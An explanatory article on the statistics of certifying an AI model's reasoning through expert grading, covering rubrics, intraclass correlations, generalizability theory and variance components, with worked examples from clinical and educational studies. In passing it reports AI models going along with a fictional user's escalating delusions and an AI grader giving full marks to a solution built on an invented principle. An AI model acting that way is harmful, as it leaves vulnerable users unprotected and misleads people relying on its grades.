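# How many expert raters and cases are needed to certify the quality of an AI model's reasoning

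## What does it mean to certify an AI model's reasoning, and why do the raters and cases matter?

Certifying an AI model's reasoning means declaring, based on a study, that the reasoning meets some standard. In a typical study, the organisers collect cases, which are problems or scenarios from the field where people will use the model. The model writes out its reasoning and a conclusion for each case. Raters, who are experts in the field, then grade that writing against a rubric, which is a written set of criteria with a scale. The model is certified if the grades are good enough.

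A different panel of experts or a different set of cases would have produced somewhat different grades, though. People who rely on the certificate will use the AI model on cases nobody graded, and they need some assurance that another competent panel would have reached the same verdict. The number of raters and cases needed depends on how much the grades vary across raters and cases, and on what the certificate claims.

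### Grading the reasoning apart from the answer

In an invented case, a 67-year-old man has felt tired for three months, and a blood test shows anaemia with low iron. Asked what his doctor should do next, an AI model recommends referring him for an examination of the stomach and bowel. Its stated reason is that tiredness in a man of his age usually means bowel cancer.

The recommendation is right, but the reasoning is wrong. The low iron points to the gut, because slow bleeding there (sometimes from a cancer) can deplete the body's iron. Tiredness usually has other causes, so by the same reasoning a tired man with normal blood would be sent for a bowel examination he does not need.

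A rubric for the reasoning might look like this, with 2 and 4 for answers in between:

- 5: every step is correct, and together the steps support the conclusion.
- 3: the conclusion has some support, but a step is weak or missing.
- 1: the conclusion rests on a false step, or a step could harm a patient.

A strict rater gives the answer a 1 because its only stated reason is false. Another gives it a 3, reasoning that the AI model chose the right test and that the low iron probably influenced that choice. Both can defend their grades from the rubric, though they would have agreed at once if they had been grading only the recommendation.

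Researchers already score a model's answer and its reasoning separately. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) uses one rubric that scores the chosen answer 0 or 1 and another that scores the reasoning from 0 to 5. In *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) describe a much finer rubric for a planned study of clinical reasoning. It has 13 items in four domains, from gathering data to recognising uncertainty, and describes what earns a 1, 2 or 3 on each item. They estimate that grading takes 15 to 20 minutes per response, so the choice of how many raters and cases to use depends on budget as well as statistics.

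Reasoning is worth the extra effort to check because a correct answer can hide flaws in it, even in school arithmetic. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a set of maths solutions that reach a correct answer through broken reasoning. One concludes that a toy collection contains 20 trucks by citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" instead of doing the sum. GPT-6 Astra, one of the AI models they asked to grade it, gave it full marks. The 195 American adults in the study, who were not specialists, judged about 75% of such solutions correctly, and did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step. In medicine, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* reports that AI models are consistently weaker at drawing up a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) than at naming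 the final diagnosis.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call written reasoning valid when its steps are correct and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. They call it faithful when it reflects what the AI model relied on. An expert can judge validity by reading, but faithfulness needs a different test, such as changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. A certificate based on expert grades therefore covers only the written reasoning, and Agha and colleagues restrict their rubric in the same way.

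### Three claims a certificate can make

"This AI model reasons well" is too vague to test, but it can be replaced with more specific claims. An *average claim* is that the mean grade over all the relevant cases is above a pass mark, say 4 out of 5. A *ranking claim* is that one AI model reasons better than another. A *rare-error claim* is that serious reasoning errors occur in fewer than a stated share of cases, say 1 in 100.

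An AI model can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. Suppose one model scores 5 on 98 of 100 cases and 1 on the other two, where its reasoning would have harmed a patient. Its average is 4.92. A second model that scores 4 on every case averages 4.00 and would have harmed nobody. The first model has the higher average and ranks first, but it fails a rare-error claim that allows at most 1 such error in 100 cases.

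These claims also require different kinds of agreement among raters. If one rater grades everything a point lower than her colleagues but grades both AI models on the same cases, her harshness doesn't change how the models rank. It does affect a claim about a model's average score, because her grades pull the mean towards the pass mark or below it. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for ratings of photographs. Choosing the highest-rated faces requires only that raters order them consistently, while choosing the faces above a preset score requires that raters agree on the score itself. For a rare-error claim, raters need to agree on whether a particular step counts as a serious error, and two raters whose averages match can still disagree about that.

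### Cases and raters as samples

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats the items and judges in a study as a sample from a larger universe that the organisers could equally well have used. Researchers in educational testing do the same. For example, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both its essay tasks and its graders, human and AI, as samples. A certificate therefore requires someone to write down which populations the cases and raters come from before deciding how many of each are needed. The cases might be first visits to a general practitioner by adults with type 2 diabetes, and the raters might be diabetes specialists with at least five years in practice.

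The alternative is to treat the cases in the study as the only ones of interest, which statisticians call treating them as fixed. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population because it includes the chance involved in which questions ended up in the set. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its announcement of the work, *New Report*, that two AI models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the population.

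Agha and colleagues plan to use both approaches. They treat their first five cases as fixed, because they picked them by hand, and a further 100 as a sample from a larger bank. Their panel originally wrote seven cases for the first stage but dropped two because its members could not all agree on the ideal answer. Dropping them should make the grading less ambiguous, but it also narrows the population of cases. The results may not carry over to problems on which good clinicians disagree, where users would arguably most want to know how the AI model reasons.

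Raters can also be treated as fixed, meaning that the raters in the study are the only ones of interest, but this is rarely a sensible choice. Koo and Li (2016) point out in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* that the results then cannot extend to other raters, even ones with the same training. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark go further in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, arguing that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed. Their view seems right for certification, where the opinions of six particular doctors matter almost entirely as a guide to what doctors in general would think.

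The organisers also have to decide who grades what. In a crossed design, every rater grades every case, while in a nested design, each rater grades different cases. With six raters and 60 cases, a crossed design needs 360 grades, and a nested design with ten cases per rater needs 60. At 15 to 20 minutes a grade, the crossed design takes 90 to 120 hours of expert time and the nested design takes 15 to 20. But if one rater's ten cases get low grades in the nested design, nobody can tell whether the rater was harsh or the cases were hard.

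Many studies use a design between fully crossed and fully nested, in which raters overlap on some of the material. Agha and colleagues, for instance, have a panel of three examiners and will send each response to two of them. This is a reasonable compromise as long as the analysis matches the design. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes analyse such data as if the design had been fully crossed or fully nested, because they lack guidance on other designs.

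### Agreement among raters

A measurement is reliable if repeating the procedure gives the same result, and valid if the procedure measures the right thing. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but still wrong. Similarly, experts who are all impressed by confident technical prose will agree with one another's grades, and adding more raters with the same taste will not expose the mistake. Validity also requires reliability, because grades that change with every panel cannot be a valid measure of anything.

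The usual measure of reliability among raters is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the things graded. The rest comes from the raters and from unexplained noise. An ICC of 1 means the raters' grades are identical, while an ICC near 0 means that knowing a grade barely helps you identify which answer received it.

Published ICCs come in several versions, which can give very different values on the same data. The ICC for a panel's average grade is nearly always higher than the ICC for a single rater's grade, because individual quirks partly cancel in the average. Versions also differ in how they treat severity, a rater's stable tendency to grade lower than others. An ICC for absolute agreement counts differences in severity as error, which suits a claim about an average, while an ICC for consistency ignores them, which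 can be enough for a claim about a ranking.

Koo and Li point out that a low ICC can reflect poor agreement among raters, but also a lack of variety in the things they rated. If six answers are all about equally good, even small disagreements among raters will hide the slight differences in quality between the answers.

### Thirty clinicians and one case

In *CDTD-Agent*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built and tested an AI system for diabetes care that looks up textbooks, guidelines and past cases before it answers. They gave one complex case of type 2 diabetes to the system, three general-purpose AI models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Doubao) and two doctors. Thirty senior clinicians then graded the six care plans from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, such as safety and diagnostic consistency, without knowing who or what had written each plan. The dimensions concern the plan more than the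 reasoning behind it, although the prompt did ask for the rationale for important decisions. A study of reasoning alone would also have to settle how many raters and cases to use.

The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.045 on diagnostic consistency to 0.771 on the appropriateness of Western medical treatment. For the average of all 30 raters, it ranged from 0.585 to 0.990. Averaging raises the ICC because it reduces the variance that comes from raters and noise. At 0.045, real differences between the plans account for 4.5% of the variance, and raters and noise account for the other 95.5%. Averaging 30 raters divides the 95.5 by 30, which leaves about 3.2, so real differences now account for 4.5 out of 7.7, or a little under 0.6.

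It would be natural to read 0.045 as a sign that the clinicians had no shared idea of a consistent diagnosis. The published means and standard deviations suggest something milder. On diagnostic consistency, the variance of the clinicians' grades for the same plan averages about 0.83. On Western treatment it averages about 0.56. So the clinicians did disagree more about diagnosis, but only by a factor of one and a half. The variance among the six plans' mean grades differs far more, at about 0.05 for diagnosis and 1.9 for treatment. All six plans had mean grades between 3.70 and 4.33 on diagnosis. On treatment, the three general-purpose AI models scored between 1.37 and 1.60, while the two doctors and the new system scored around 4. Most of the gap between 0.045 and 0.771 comes from the plans. (With only six plans, both figures are also rough: the 95% interval for the lower one runs from 0.009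 to 0.259.)

The high agreement on treatment did not establish what the grades meant. Doubao had the lowest mean treatment grade, 1.37. Two clinicians later reviewed the three general-purpose AI models' plans across eight areas and judged that Doubao had dealt adequately with five, and the other two models with none. They used a different checklist, so their review doesn't prove the 30 clinicians wrong. But Zhang and colleagues had not collected the original raters' reasons, so nobody can now tell why the grades were low.

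A design like this supports a fairly precise statement about six documents. The new system's plan had a mean safety grade of 4.33, with a standard deviation of 0.71 across raters. If the 30 raters are a fair sample of senior clinicians, the standard error due to the choice of raters is 0.71 divided by the square root of 30, or about 0.13. Twenty-eight of them worked at top-tier Chinese hospitals, so the population they represent may be narrower than that. The design also supports a limited comparison between plans. The system's plan scored significantly higher than all three general-purpose AI models' plans on five of the eight dimensions.

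None of this extends to a second patient. With ten times as many clinicians, the standard error of 0.13 would fall to about 0.04, but it would still not account for the choice of case, because one case gives no information about how much grades vary between cases. The study therefore cannot support an average claim about diabetes care or a ranking claim about the AI models themselves. The ranking claim has the further problem that each model produced only one answer and might have written a better or worse one on a second attempt. A rare-error claim has the least support. Even if all 30 clinicians had found the system's plan free of serious errors, an AI model that makes such errors in a third of its answers would pass that test two times out of three. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more experts did not mean more cases or more runs of the AI models, and they call for a study with many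 cases.

Thirty raters grading six plans for one case produce 180 grades on each dimension. Three raters grading six plans for each of ten cases would have taken the same grading effort. That design would have estimated each plan's grade less precisely, but it would have given at least a first look at how performance varies from patient to patient.

A rule of thumb can't settle whether three raters and ten cases would be a good split, or whether 180 grades would be anywhere near enough. Koo and Li suggest at least 30 varied subjects and at least three raters for a reliability study, which is sensible advice for estimating an ICC but was never meant as a standard for certification. NIST says that no one-size-fits-all formula exists for quantifying AI performance. The money should go to raters if experts disagree sharply about the same answer while the AI model reasons about equally well on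 every case, and to cases if the model is excellent on some and poor on others. In the second situation, putting 30 raters on one case is close to the worst way to spend it. Finding out which situation holds in a given field requires measuring the variance components, the parts of the variation in grades that come from cases, from raters and from their combinations. A claim that errors are rare needs many cases however well the raters agree.

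## How does generalizability theory turn grades into a study size?

Generalizability theory is a method for working out how much of the variation in grades comes from each source, and then predicting how precise a study of a different size would be. Researchers in educational testing developed it for work marked by hand, such as essays and practical science tasks. Older test theory treated every score as a true score plus a single error term, so test designers couldn't use it to decide whether to add more questions or more markers.

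The theory began with *Theory of Generalizability* (Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser, 1963), which Shavelson and Webb (1981) identify in *Generalizability Theory* as the first article on the subject. The theory redefined reliability as how well one can generalise from one observation to a universe of observations. In 1965, Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam extended it to two facets, which are conditions of measurement that could have been different, such as the cases or the raters. According to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), most researchers associate the theory's beginning with a 1972 book, but the research for that book dates mainly from the 1960s.

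### Seven effects in one grade

Suppose several AI models answer the same cases, and the same raters grade every answer from 1 to 5. The average over all models, cases and raters is 3.6, but one rater gives one answer a 2. The theory splits the gap of 1.6 points into seven effects. The sizes in this table are invented:

| Effect | What it means | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Model | This AI model scores higher than most, averaged over all cases and raters | +0.3 |
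| Case | AI models in general score lower on this case | −0.5 |
| Rater | This rater is more severe than most | −0.4 |
| Model × case | This AI model does worse on this case than its own average and the case's difficulty would predict | −0.6 |
| Model × rater | This rater likes this AI model's style slightly more than other raters do | +0.1 |
| Case × rater | This rater is especially strict about this kind of case | −0.2 |
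| Residual | Everything else, such as a lapse of attention or a reaction to one phrase | −0.3 |

Nobody can observe these effects for a single grade. With enough grades, though, researchers can estimate how much each kind of effect varies, and that variance is its variance component. Writing V for a variance component, m for the AI model, c for the case and r for the rater, the variance of a single grade is

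V(m) + V(c) + V(r) + V(mc) + V(mr) + V(cr) + V(mcr)

where V(mcr) is the residual. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the same seven components for AI models, test items and raters.

The residual combines a rater's consistent reaction to one AI model's approach to one case, such as disliking it, with variation in how that rater would grade the same answer on different days. Separating the two would require the rater to grade the same answer twice, and few studies have the resources for that.

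An AI model can write a different answer each time someone gives it the same case. If the organisers collect only one answer per case, they can't tell an unlucky answer from a case the model is bad at, so this variation, which could be large, ends up in V(mc). Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, describes studies of school science in which the ranking of students on a single task changed a great deal from one occasion to the next, although their ranking over all the tasks hardly changed.

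Researchers estimate the components in a G study (G for generalizability). They then do a D study (D for decision), which uses those components to predict the error for any number of cases and raters the organisers are considering, without new grades. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module from an American association for educational measurement, recommends a large, fully crossed G study because crossing lets researchers separate the effects. The module also warns about "the problem of one". If a study has only one case or only one rater, researchers cannot estimate the variance of that facet. The diabetes study had only one patient, so it could not yield V(mc).

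### Two kinds of error and two coefficients

A D study deals with averages over several cases and raters. The average of *n* independent effects has a variance *n* times smaller than that of a single effect. Variance components that involve cases but not raters are therefore divided by the number of cases, n_c, and those that involve raters but not cases are divided by the number of raters, n_r. Components that involve both are divided by the product, n_c × n_r.

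Which components count as error depends on the claim. In a ranking claim, two AI models have answered the same cases and the same raters have graded them. Hard cases and severe raters affect both averages equally, so only the effects specific to each AI model remain:

Relative error variance = V(mc)/n_c + V(mr)/n_r + V(mcr)/(n_c n_r)

The difference between the two averages has twice this variance, because each model brings its own error.

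An average claim is about one model, so the case effect, the rater effect and their interaction don't cancel as they do when two models are compared. The absolute error variance is therefore the relative error variance plus V(c)/n_c + V(r)/n_r + V(cr)/(n_c n_r).

Each kind of error has a matching coefficient:

Generalizability coefficient = V(m) / (V(m) + relative error variance)

Dependability coefficient = V(m) / (V(m) + absolute error variance)

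The generalizability and dependability coefficients both run from 0 to 1 and give the share of variance in average scores that reflects real differences between the AI models. The dependability coefficient is never higher than the generalizability coefficient, because it uses absolute error, which includes everything in relative error. Many researchers aim for 0.80, but this is only a convention.

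The Spearman–Brown formula, which is older than the theory, turns out to be a special case. Suppose there is only one kind of error, with variance E for a single grade, so that the reliability of one grade is ρ = V/(V + E), where V is the variance between the things ranked. Averaging *n* grades reduces the error variance to E/n. Putting this into the coefficient and writing E in terms of ρ gives

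Reliability of the average = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This formula accounts for the rise in reliability from 0.045 for one clinician to 0.585 for the average of 30 in the diabetes study. It also applies to test length. In the Stanford chapter's example, a 50-item benchmark has a reliability of 0.80, which rises to 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200.

The formula does not hold when there are two facets and only one of them grows, because it assumes that all the error shrinks with *n*. Adding raters does not change V(mc)/n_c.

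### A science test in California

Brennan works through a real example from the California Assessment Program's 1989–90 statewide science test. Students rotated through five stations, spending about 15 minutes at each. They worked out which materials conduct electricity, classified leaves, identified a rock, measured water, and tested lake water to find out why the fish were dying. Three raters graded every student's written work on every task from 0 to 4. Here the students stand in for the AI models and the tasks for the cases.

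The variance component for students was 0.298. The largest component was student × task, at 0.493, so the ranking of students changed considerably from one task to another. The residual was 0.148, and tasks differed somewhat in difficulty (0.092). The other components involving raters were close to zero: 0.003 for severity, 0.000 for student × rater and 0.002 for task × rater.

With nine tasks and one rater, the relative error variance is 0.493/9 + 0.000 + 0.148/9, or about 0.071. The generalizability coefficient is then 0.298/(0.298 + 0.071) = 0.81. Eight tasks would give 0.79, so nine is the smallest number that reaches 0.80. The dependability coefficient needs one more task, because differences in task difficulty also count as error. With ten tasks it is 0.796, which Brennan rounds to 0.80.

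A second rater for each piece of work would help only with the residual, since the other rater terms are already almost nothing. At nine tasks the residual contributes 0.016 to the error variance and student × task contributes 0.055, so even a perfect panel would remove less than a quarter of the error. Brennan's components give these results for several designs:

| Tasks | Raters | Grades per student | Generalizability | Dependability |
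|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 27 | 1 | 27 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The original design, with five tasks and three raters, used more grades than the nine-task design with one rater but gave a worse result. Even an unlimited number of raters on the same five tasks would have raised its generalizability coefficient only to 0.75.

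Agreement between the raters would have made the grades look much more reliable. If two raters grade the same students on one task, the correlation between their grades is about (0.298 + 0.493)/(0.298 + 0.493 + 0.148), or 0.84, but the generalizability coefficient for one task and one rater is only 0.32. The correlation is higher because both raters grade the same task, so a student who happens to be good at classifying leaves gets a high grade from both. Brennan argues that such inter-rater coefficients are almost always too high as estimates of how well scores generalise, because student × task variance counts as real ability when it should count as error.

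Hiring one rater and spending the rest of the budget on cases makes sense for certifying an AI model only if the components are similar to California's. Brennan attributes the tiny rater components to a well-defined rubric and well-trained raters, and says such components are common in tests of this type but not inevitable. In 1912 and 1913, Starch and Elliott showed that teachers gave a wide range of grades to the same English essays and geometry answers, probably because they had no agreed rubric or training. Experts judging whether a chain of clinical reasoning is coherent may be more like those teachers than like trained raters scoring rock-identification sheets.

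### When there is only one AI model

Both coefficients depend on V(m), the variance between models, but a certificate usually concerns one AI model, which has no such variance. The organisers could estimate V(m) from a group of other AI models, but the coefficients would then depend on which models they chose. Adding a few very weak models would raise V(m) and the coefficients without making the score of the model being certified any more precise.

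V(m), the variance between AI models, is hard to estimate even with many models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 grades that AI judges gave to dozens of AI systems. Its estimate of the measurement error in points was uncertain by roughly 7% either way, while its estimate of the variance between systems was uncertain by over 100%. The variance estimate is less certain because it rests on only a few dozen systems, whereas the error estimate draws on every item and judge.

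A coefficient can be misleading when scores barely vary, as a study of chatbots and delusions shows. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 AI models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imagined month. The messages come from a fictional user who starts out stressed and short of sleep, comes to believe that algorithms control the people around him, and ends up convinced that the chatbot is his secret ally. Four trained psychology students graded all 449 replies on how far the AI model had recognised the problem, from 1 (it treated the user's claims as ordinary questions about technology) to 4 (it consistently treated them as signs of illness).

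Sterna and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.761 over all the models. For individual models, it ranged from 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to below zero for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The raters agreed most on these last four models, whose consensus grades stayed at the lowest stage for all 30 days, even though a negative alpha normally means that raters agree less often than chance would predict.

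In an invented example, two raters grade 30 replies and give each a 1, except that each rater gives one 2, to different replies. They agree on 28 of the 30 replies, or 93%. Because nearly every grade is a 1, two grades drawn at random would also match about 93% of the time, so alpha is −0.02. Rejecting the grades because of this low alpha would mean discarding an almost unanimous verdict.

For a single AI model, the right quantity is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the average over all admissible cases and raters. It is in the same units as the grades and doesn't depend on any other model. Brennan similarly argues that a reliability coefficient may be of little value for a test with a fixed standard if differences between the people tested don't matter. He also uses the standard error to set a pass mark. With eight California tasks, one rater and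 a required standard of 2, a student would need to score at least 2.6 for an examiner to be 95% confident that the student had met the standard.

### Three terms for one AI model

For one AI model, the seven components reduce to three. The model's own effect is no longer error, because it is part of the average the organisers want to know. A hard case lowers this model's grade whether it is hard for every AI model or only for this one, so V(c) and V(mc) combine into a single case term, A. In the same way, V(r) and V(mr) combine into a rater term, B, and V(cr) and V(mcr) into a residual term, C.

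In a crossed design, the measured average equals the true average plus the mean of n_c case effects, the mean of n_r rater effects and the mean of n_c × n_r residuals. If these are independent, their variances add:

Error variance = A/n_c + B/n_r + C/(n_c n_r)

The standard error is the square root of this. It is the absolute error from before with the terms regrouped.

To see how A, B and C come out of actual grades, take two raters who grade an AI model's reasoning on four cases:

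| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Case 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Case 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Case 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Rater average | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Rater 1 grades half a point above the overall average and Rater 2 half a point below. For case 4, whose average is 3.0, we would expect grades of 3.5 and 2.5. The actual grades are 4 and 2, so each differs from the expected grade by half a point. Both grades for case 2 are also off by half a point, and the other four grades fit exactly. The squared differences add up to 1. Dividing by 3, which is (4 − 1) × (2 − 1), gives C = 0.33.

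The variance of the four case averages is 0.83. Each case average contains two residuals, which contribute C/2, or 0.17, to that variance. Subtracting this leaves A = 0.67. The variance of the two rater averages is 0.50, and subtracting C/4 leaves B = 0.42. The error variance is then 0.67/4 + 0.42/2 + 0.33/8, or about 0.42, so the standard error is 0.65 of a point.

Estimates from eight grades only illustrate the arithmetic. B in particular is calculated from a single difference between two people, which is very little evidence of how much experts in general differ. In small studies, the subtraction can produce a negative variance. The NCME module notes that analysts often replace it with zero.

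### Why more cases cannot make up for too few raters

The middle term, B/n_r, does not depend on the number of cases. If the two raters in the example graded 400 cases instead of four, A/n_c and C/(n_c n_r) would fall almost to zero, but B/n_r would still be 0.21. The standard error would fall from 0.65 to 0.46, and adding more cases could never bring it below about 0.456. If 20 raters each graded 40 cases instead, also producing 800 grades, the standard error would be 0.19.

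If a rater grades every case half a point too low, her average over 400 cases is also half a point too low. The only way to reduce this error in the design is to add raters, whose errors partly cancel. The students in the delusion study gave the same set of replies average grades of 2.47, 2.11, 2.09 and 2.21. The standard deviation of those four averages is about 0.17. With only one of the students as rater, an error of roughly that size would have remained no matter how many replies the student graded.

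Radiology researchers faced this problem earlier, when studying how well doctors read scans. In the most common design, according to *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, every reader rates every case under each of two tests, and the calculations can treat both readers and cases as random. In a worked example in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, doubling the number of cases from 114 to 228 halves the error variance but leaves the variance between readers unchanged.

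Much of the statistical advice about AI models has no rater term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adds the variance between questions to the average variance of repeated answers to the same question, then divides the sum by the number of questions. Under that formula, the simplest way to get a more precise score is to add questions. This is sound advice for a multiple-choice test with an answer key, but the formula leaves out the rater term, B/n_r, which is needed when experts grade the reasoning.

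Leaving out the error from the choice of grader and instructions does more damage in larger studies. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined evaluations graded by AI models. As the number of items grew, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value less often, because each new item narrowed the interval without removing the bias from that choice. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included these sources of error.

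The same applies to human raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that evaluators need a larger grading budget to get statistically significant results once the analysis accounts for how each rater behaves across items.

Ranking claims have a similar limit. Severity cancels out, but V(mr)/n_r remains, so with one rater the generalizability coefficient cannot exceed V(m)/(V(m) + V(mr)). Anand measured this ceiling on MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. For judges drawn from six current AI models, it was 0.798, just below the conventional 0.80. A single judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions, but five judges could reach it with 30. After Anand added a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate to the pool, the ceiling dropped to 0.600 and the number of judges needed rose to 25. The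 number of raters needed therefore depends on which raters are considered admissible. It also depends on the task, since the ceiling nearly disappeared when the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one.

Organisers can reduce B/n_r without collecting more grades by spreading the same number of grades over more raters. An example in the NCME module has three essay prompts and two grades per essay. If the same two raters grade everything, the generalizability coefficient is 0.74 and the absolute error variance is 0.12. If each prompt has its own two raters, six in all, the coefficient rises to 0.76 and the error variance falls to 0.10. This second design is nested, so its grades do not separate severe raters from hard prompts. One sensible arrangement is to estimate the variance components in a crossed pilot study, where every rater grades every prompt, and then use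 more raters in the main study.

### Fixed and random cases

If the organisers treat the cases as fixed, the term A/n_c disappears and the error variance for one AI model is B/n_r + C/(n_c n_r).

In the NCME example with two raters, treating the three prompts as fixed raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88, even though the grades are the same. The coefficient rises because being unusually good at one of the prompts now counts as part of the student's ability rather than as luck.

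Keller and colleagues call accuracy on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy across the wider population of questions *generalized accuracy*. They used 22 AI models and three well-known benchmarks to compare ways of calculating each.

The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. NIST explains that this gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The standard deviation includes differences in difficulty between questions, which aren't error when the result applies only to those questions. The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from how the AI model's answers to the same questions vary between runs, and running each question enough times can make it as small as desired. Repeated runs also make an estimate of generalized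 accuracy more precise, but only up to a point, because they add no new questions.

Keller and colleagues also use a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. The balance between the two can differ even when average scores are similar. A group of AI models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments are valid, but on the table problems their performance varied less between runs and more between questions. An evaluator estimating generalized accuracy on the table problems would gain relatively little from repeated runs and more from new questions.

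Treating cases as fixed gives a smaller standard error and is legitimate for a certificate limited to the 60 cases tested. Most users will want to know about the next patient, though, so the error calculation has to include A/n_c. Brennan considers it almost always preferable to treat both facets as random.

A subtler way to shrink A is to choose cases that resemble one another. Sixty variations on one straightforward diabetes patient would probably produce very consistent grades and a small standard error, even with the cases treated as random, but they would represent a universe containing little besides that patient. Brennan calls this the reliability–validity paradox and advises against increasing reliability in ways that reduce validity. The theory doesn't determine how wide the universe should be, so the organisers have to justify the range of cases they chose.

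## How much do experts disagree when they grade AI reasoning?

Published measurements range from almost no agreement to almost perfect agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for one rater was 0.087 when British clinicians graded the accuracy of diabetes advice, and 0.972 when two physicians scored diagnostic reasoning in Polish and English. Most of the evidence is agreement statistics, because few studies publish a full set of variance components. Much of it concerns advice that contains reasoning, because few studies ask experts to grade the reasoning alone.

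### Ranking answers about diabetes

Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, wrote 12 cases, each with 12 questions about continuous glucose monitors, which are sensors that track blood sugar through the day. A system built on GPT-5.1 answered all 144 questions, and six senior diabetes clinicians each answered the questions for two cases. The same clinicians then graded the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Three of them graded each answer, without knowing whether a colleague or the AI system had written it, and nobody graded their own.

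The Spearman–Brown formula converts the ICC for one rater, ρ, into the number of raters whose average grade would reach a reliability of 0.80. Solving it for the number of raters gives 4(1 − ρ)/ρ, rounded up:

| Criterion | ICC for one rater | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 | 42 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.102 | 36 |
| Clarity | 0.214 | 15 |
| Personalisation | 0.219 | 15 |
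| Actionability | 0.324 | 9 |
| Empathy | 0.324 | 9 |
| Overall quality (mean of the six) | 0.272 | 11 |

The estimate of 42 raters is very rough. The 95% interval for the accuracy ICC is 0.007 to 0.159, which corresponds to anywhere from 22 to more than 500 raters.

These numbers apply to ranking individual answers, such as deciding whether the AI system explained one patient's night-time lows better than another's. They don't apply to the system's average, which is based on 432 grades, so much of the noise in single grades cancels out. The panel could barely rank two answers on accuracy, but it could still show that the system's answers scored higher on average than the clinicians' (4.37 versus 3.58, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.69 to 0.87).

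That interval is probably too narrow for a claim about clinicians in general, because the statistical model behind it accounted for differences in how severely raters graded, but not in how strongly they preferred the AI system's answers. With only six raters, a couple who strongly preferred those answers could have noticeably changed the difference.

### Severity and scenarios in infection control

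A claim about an average score also depends on how severe the raters are. In *Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models in Clinical Infection Control* (2025), Wong, Chiu and colleagues had eight infection control nurses and eight doctors in Hong Kong grade 165 outputs from three AI models for 30 hospital scenarios. The raters scored the outputs from 1 to 10 on five criteria. Differences between raters accounted for 30% to 48% of the variance in scores, depending on the criterion. Differences between scenarios accounted for less than 3%, and the residual for 51% to 69%.

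Doctors gave the outputs an average of 38.8 out of 50, and nurses gave them 32.1. Senior doctors averaged 42.4 and junior doctors 35.2, but seniority made no difference among the nurses. Wong and colleagues suggest that doctors looked for consistency with guidelines while nurses considered whether the advice would work in practice. A panel of senior doctors would have scored the outputs about ten points higher than a panel of nurses.

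The 3% scenario effect reflects only how much scenarios differ in their average grade *across the AI models*, so it doesn't show that a handful of scenarios would have been enough. Suppose one AI model scores 8 on an outbreak scenario and 4 on a disinfection scenario, while another scores 4 on the outbreak and 8 on the disinfection. Both scenarios average 6, so the scenario effect is zero, yet each AI model's grade depends entirely on which scenario it got. Wong and colleagues' statistical model had no term for this interaction between AI model and scenario, so its variance went into the residual. In the notation of the previous section, they estimated V(c) but not V(mc), and the case term for a single AI model includes both.

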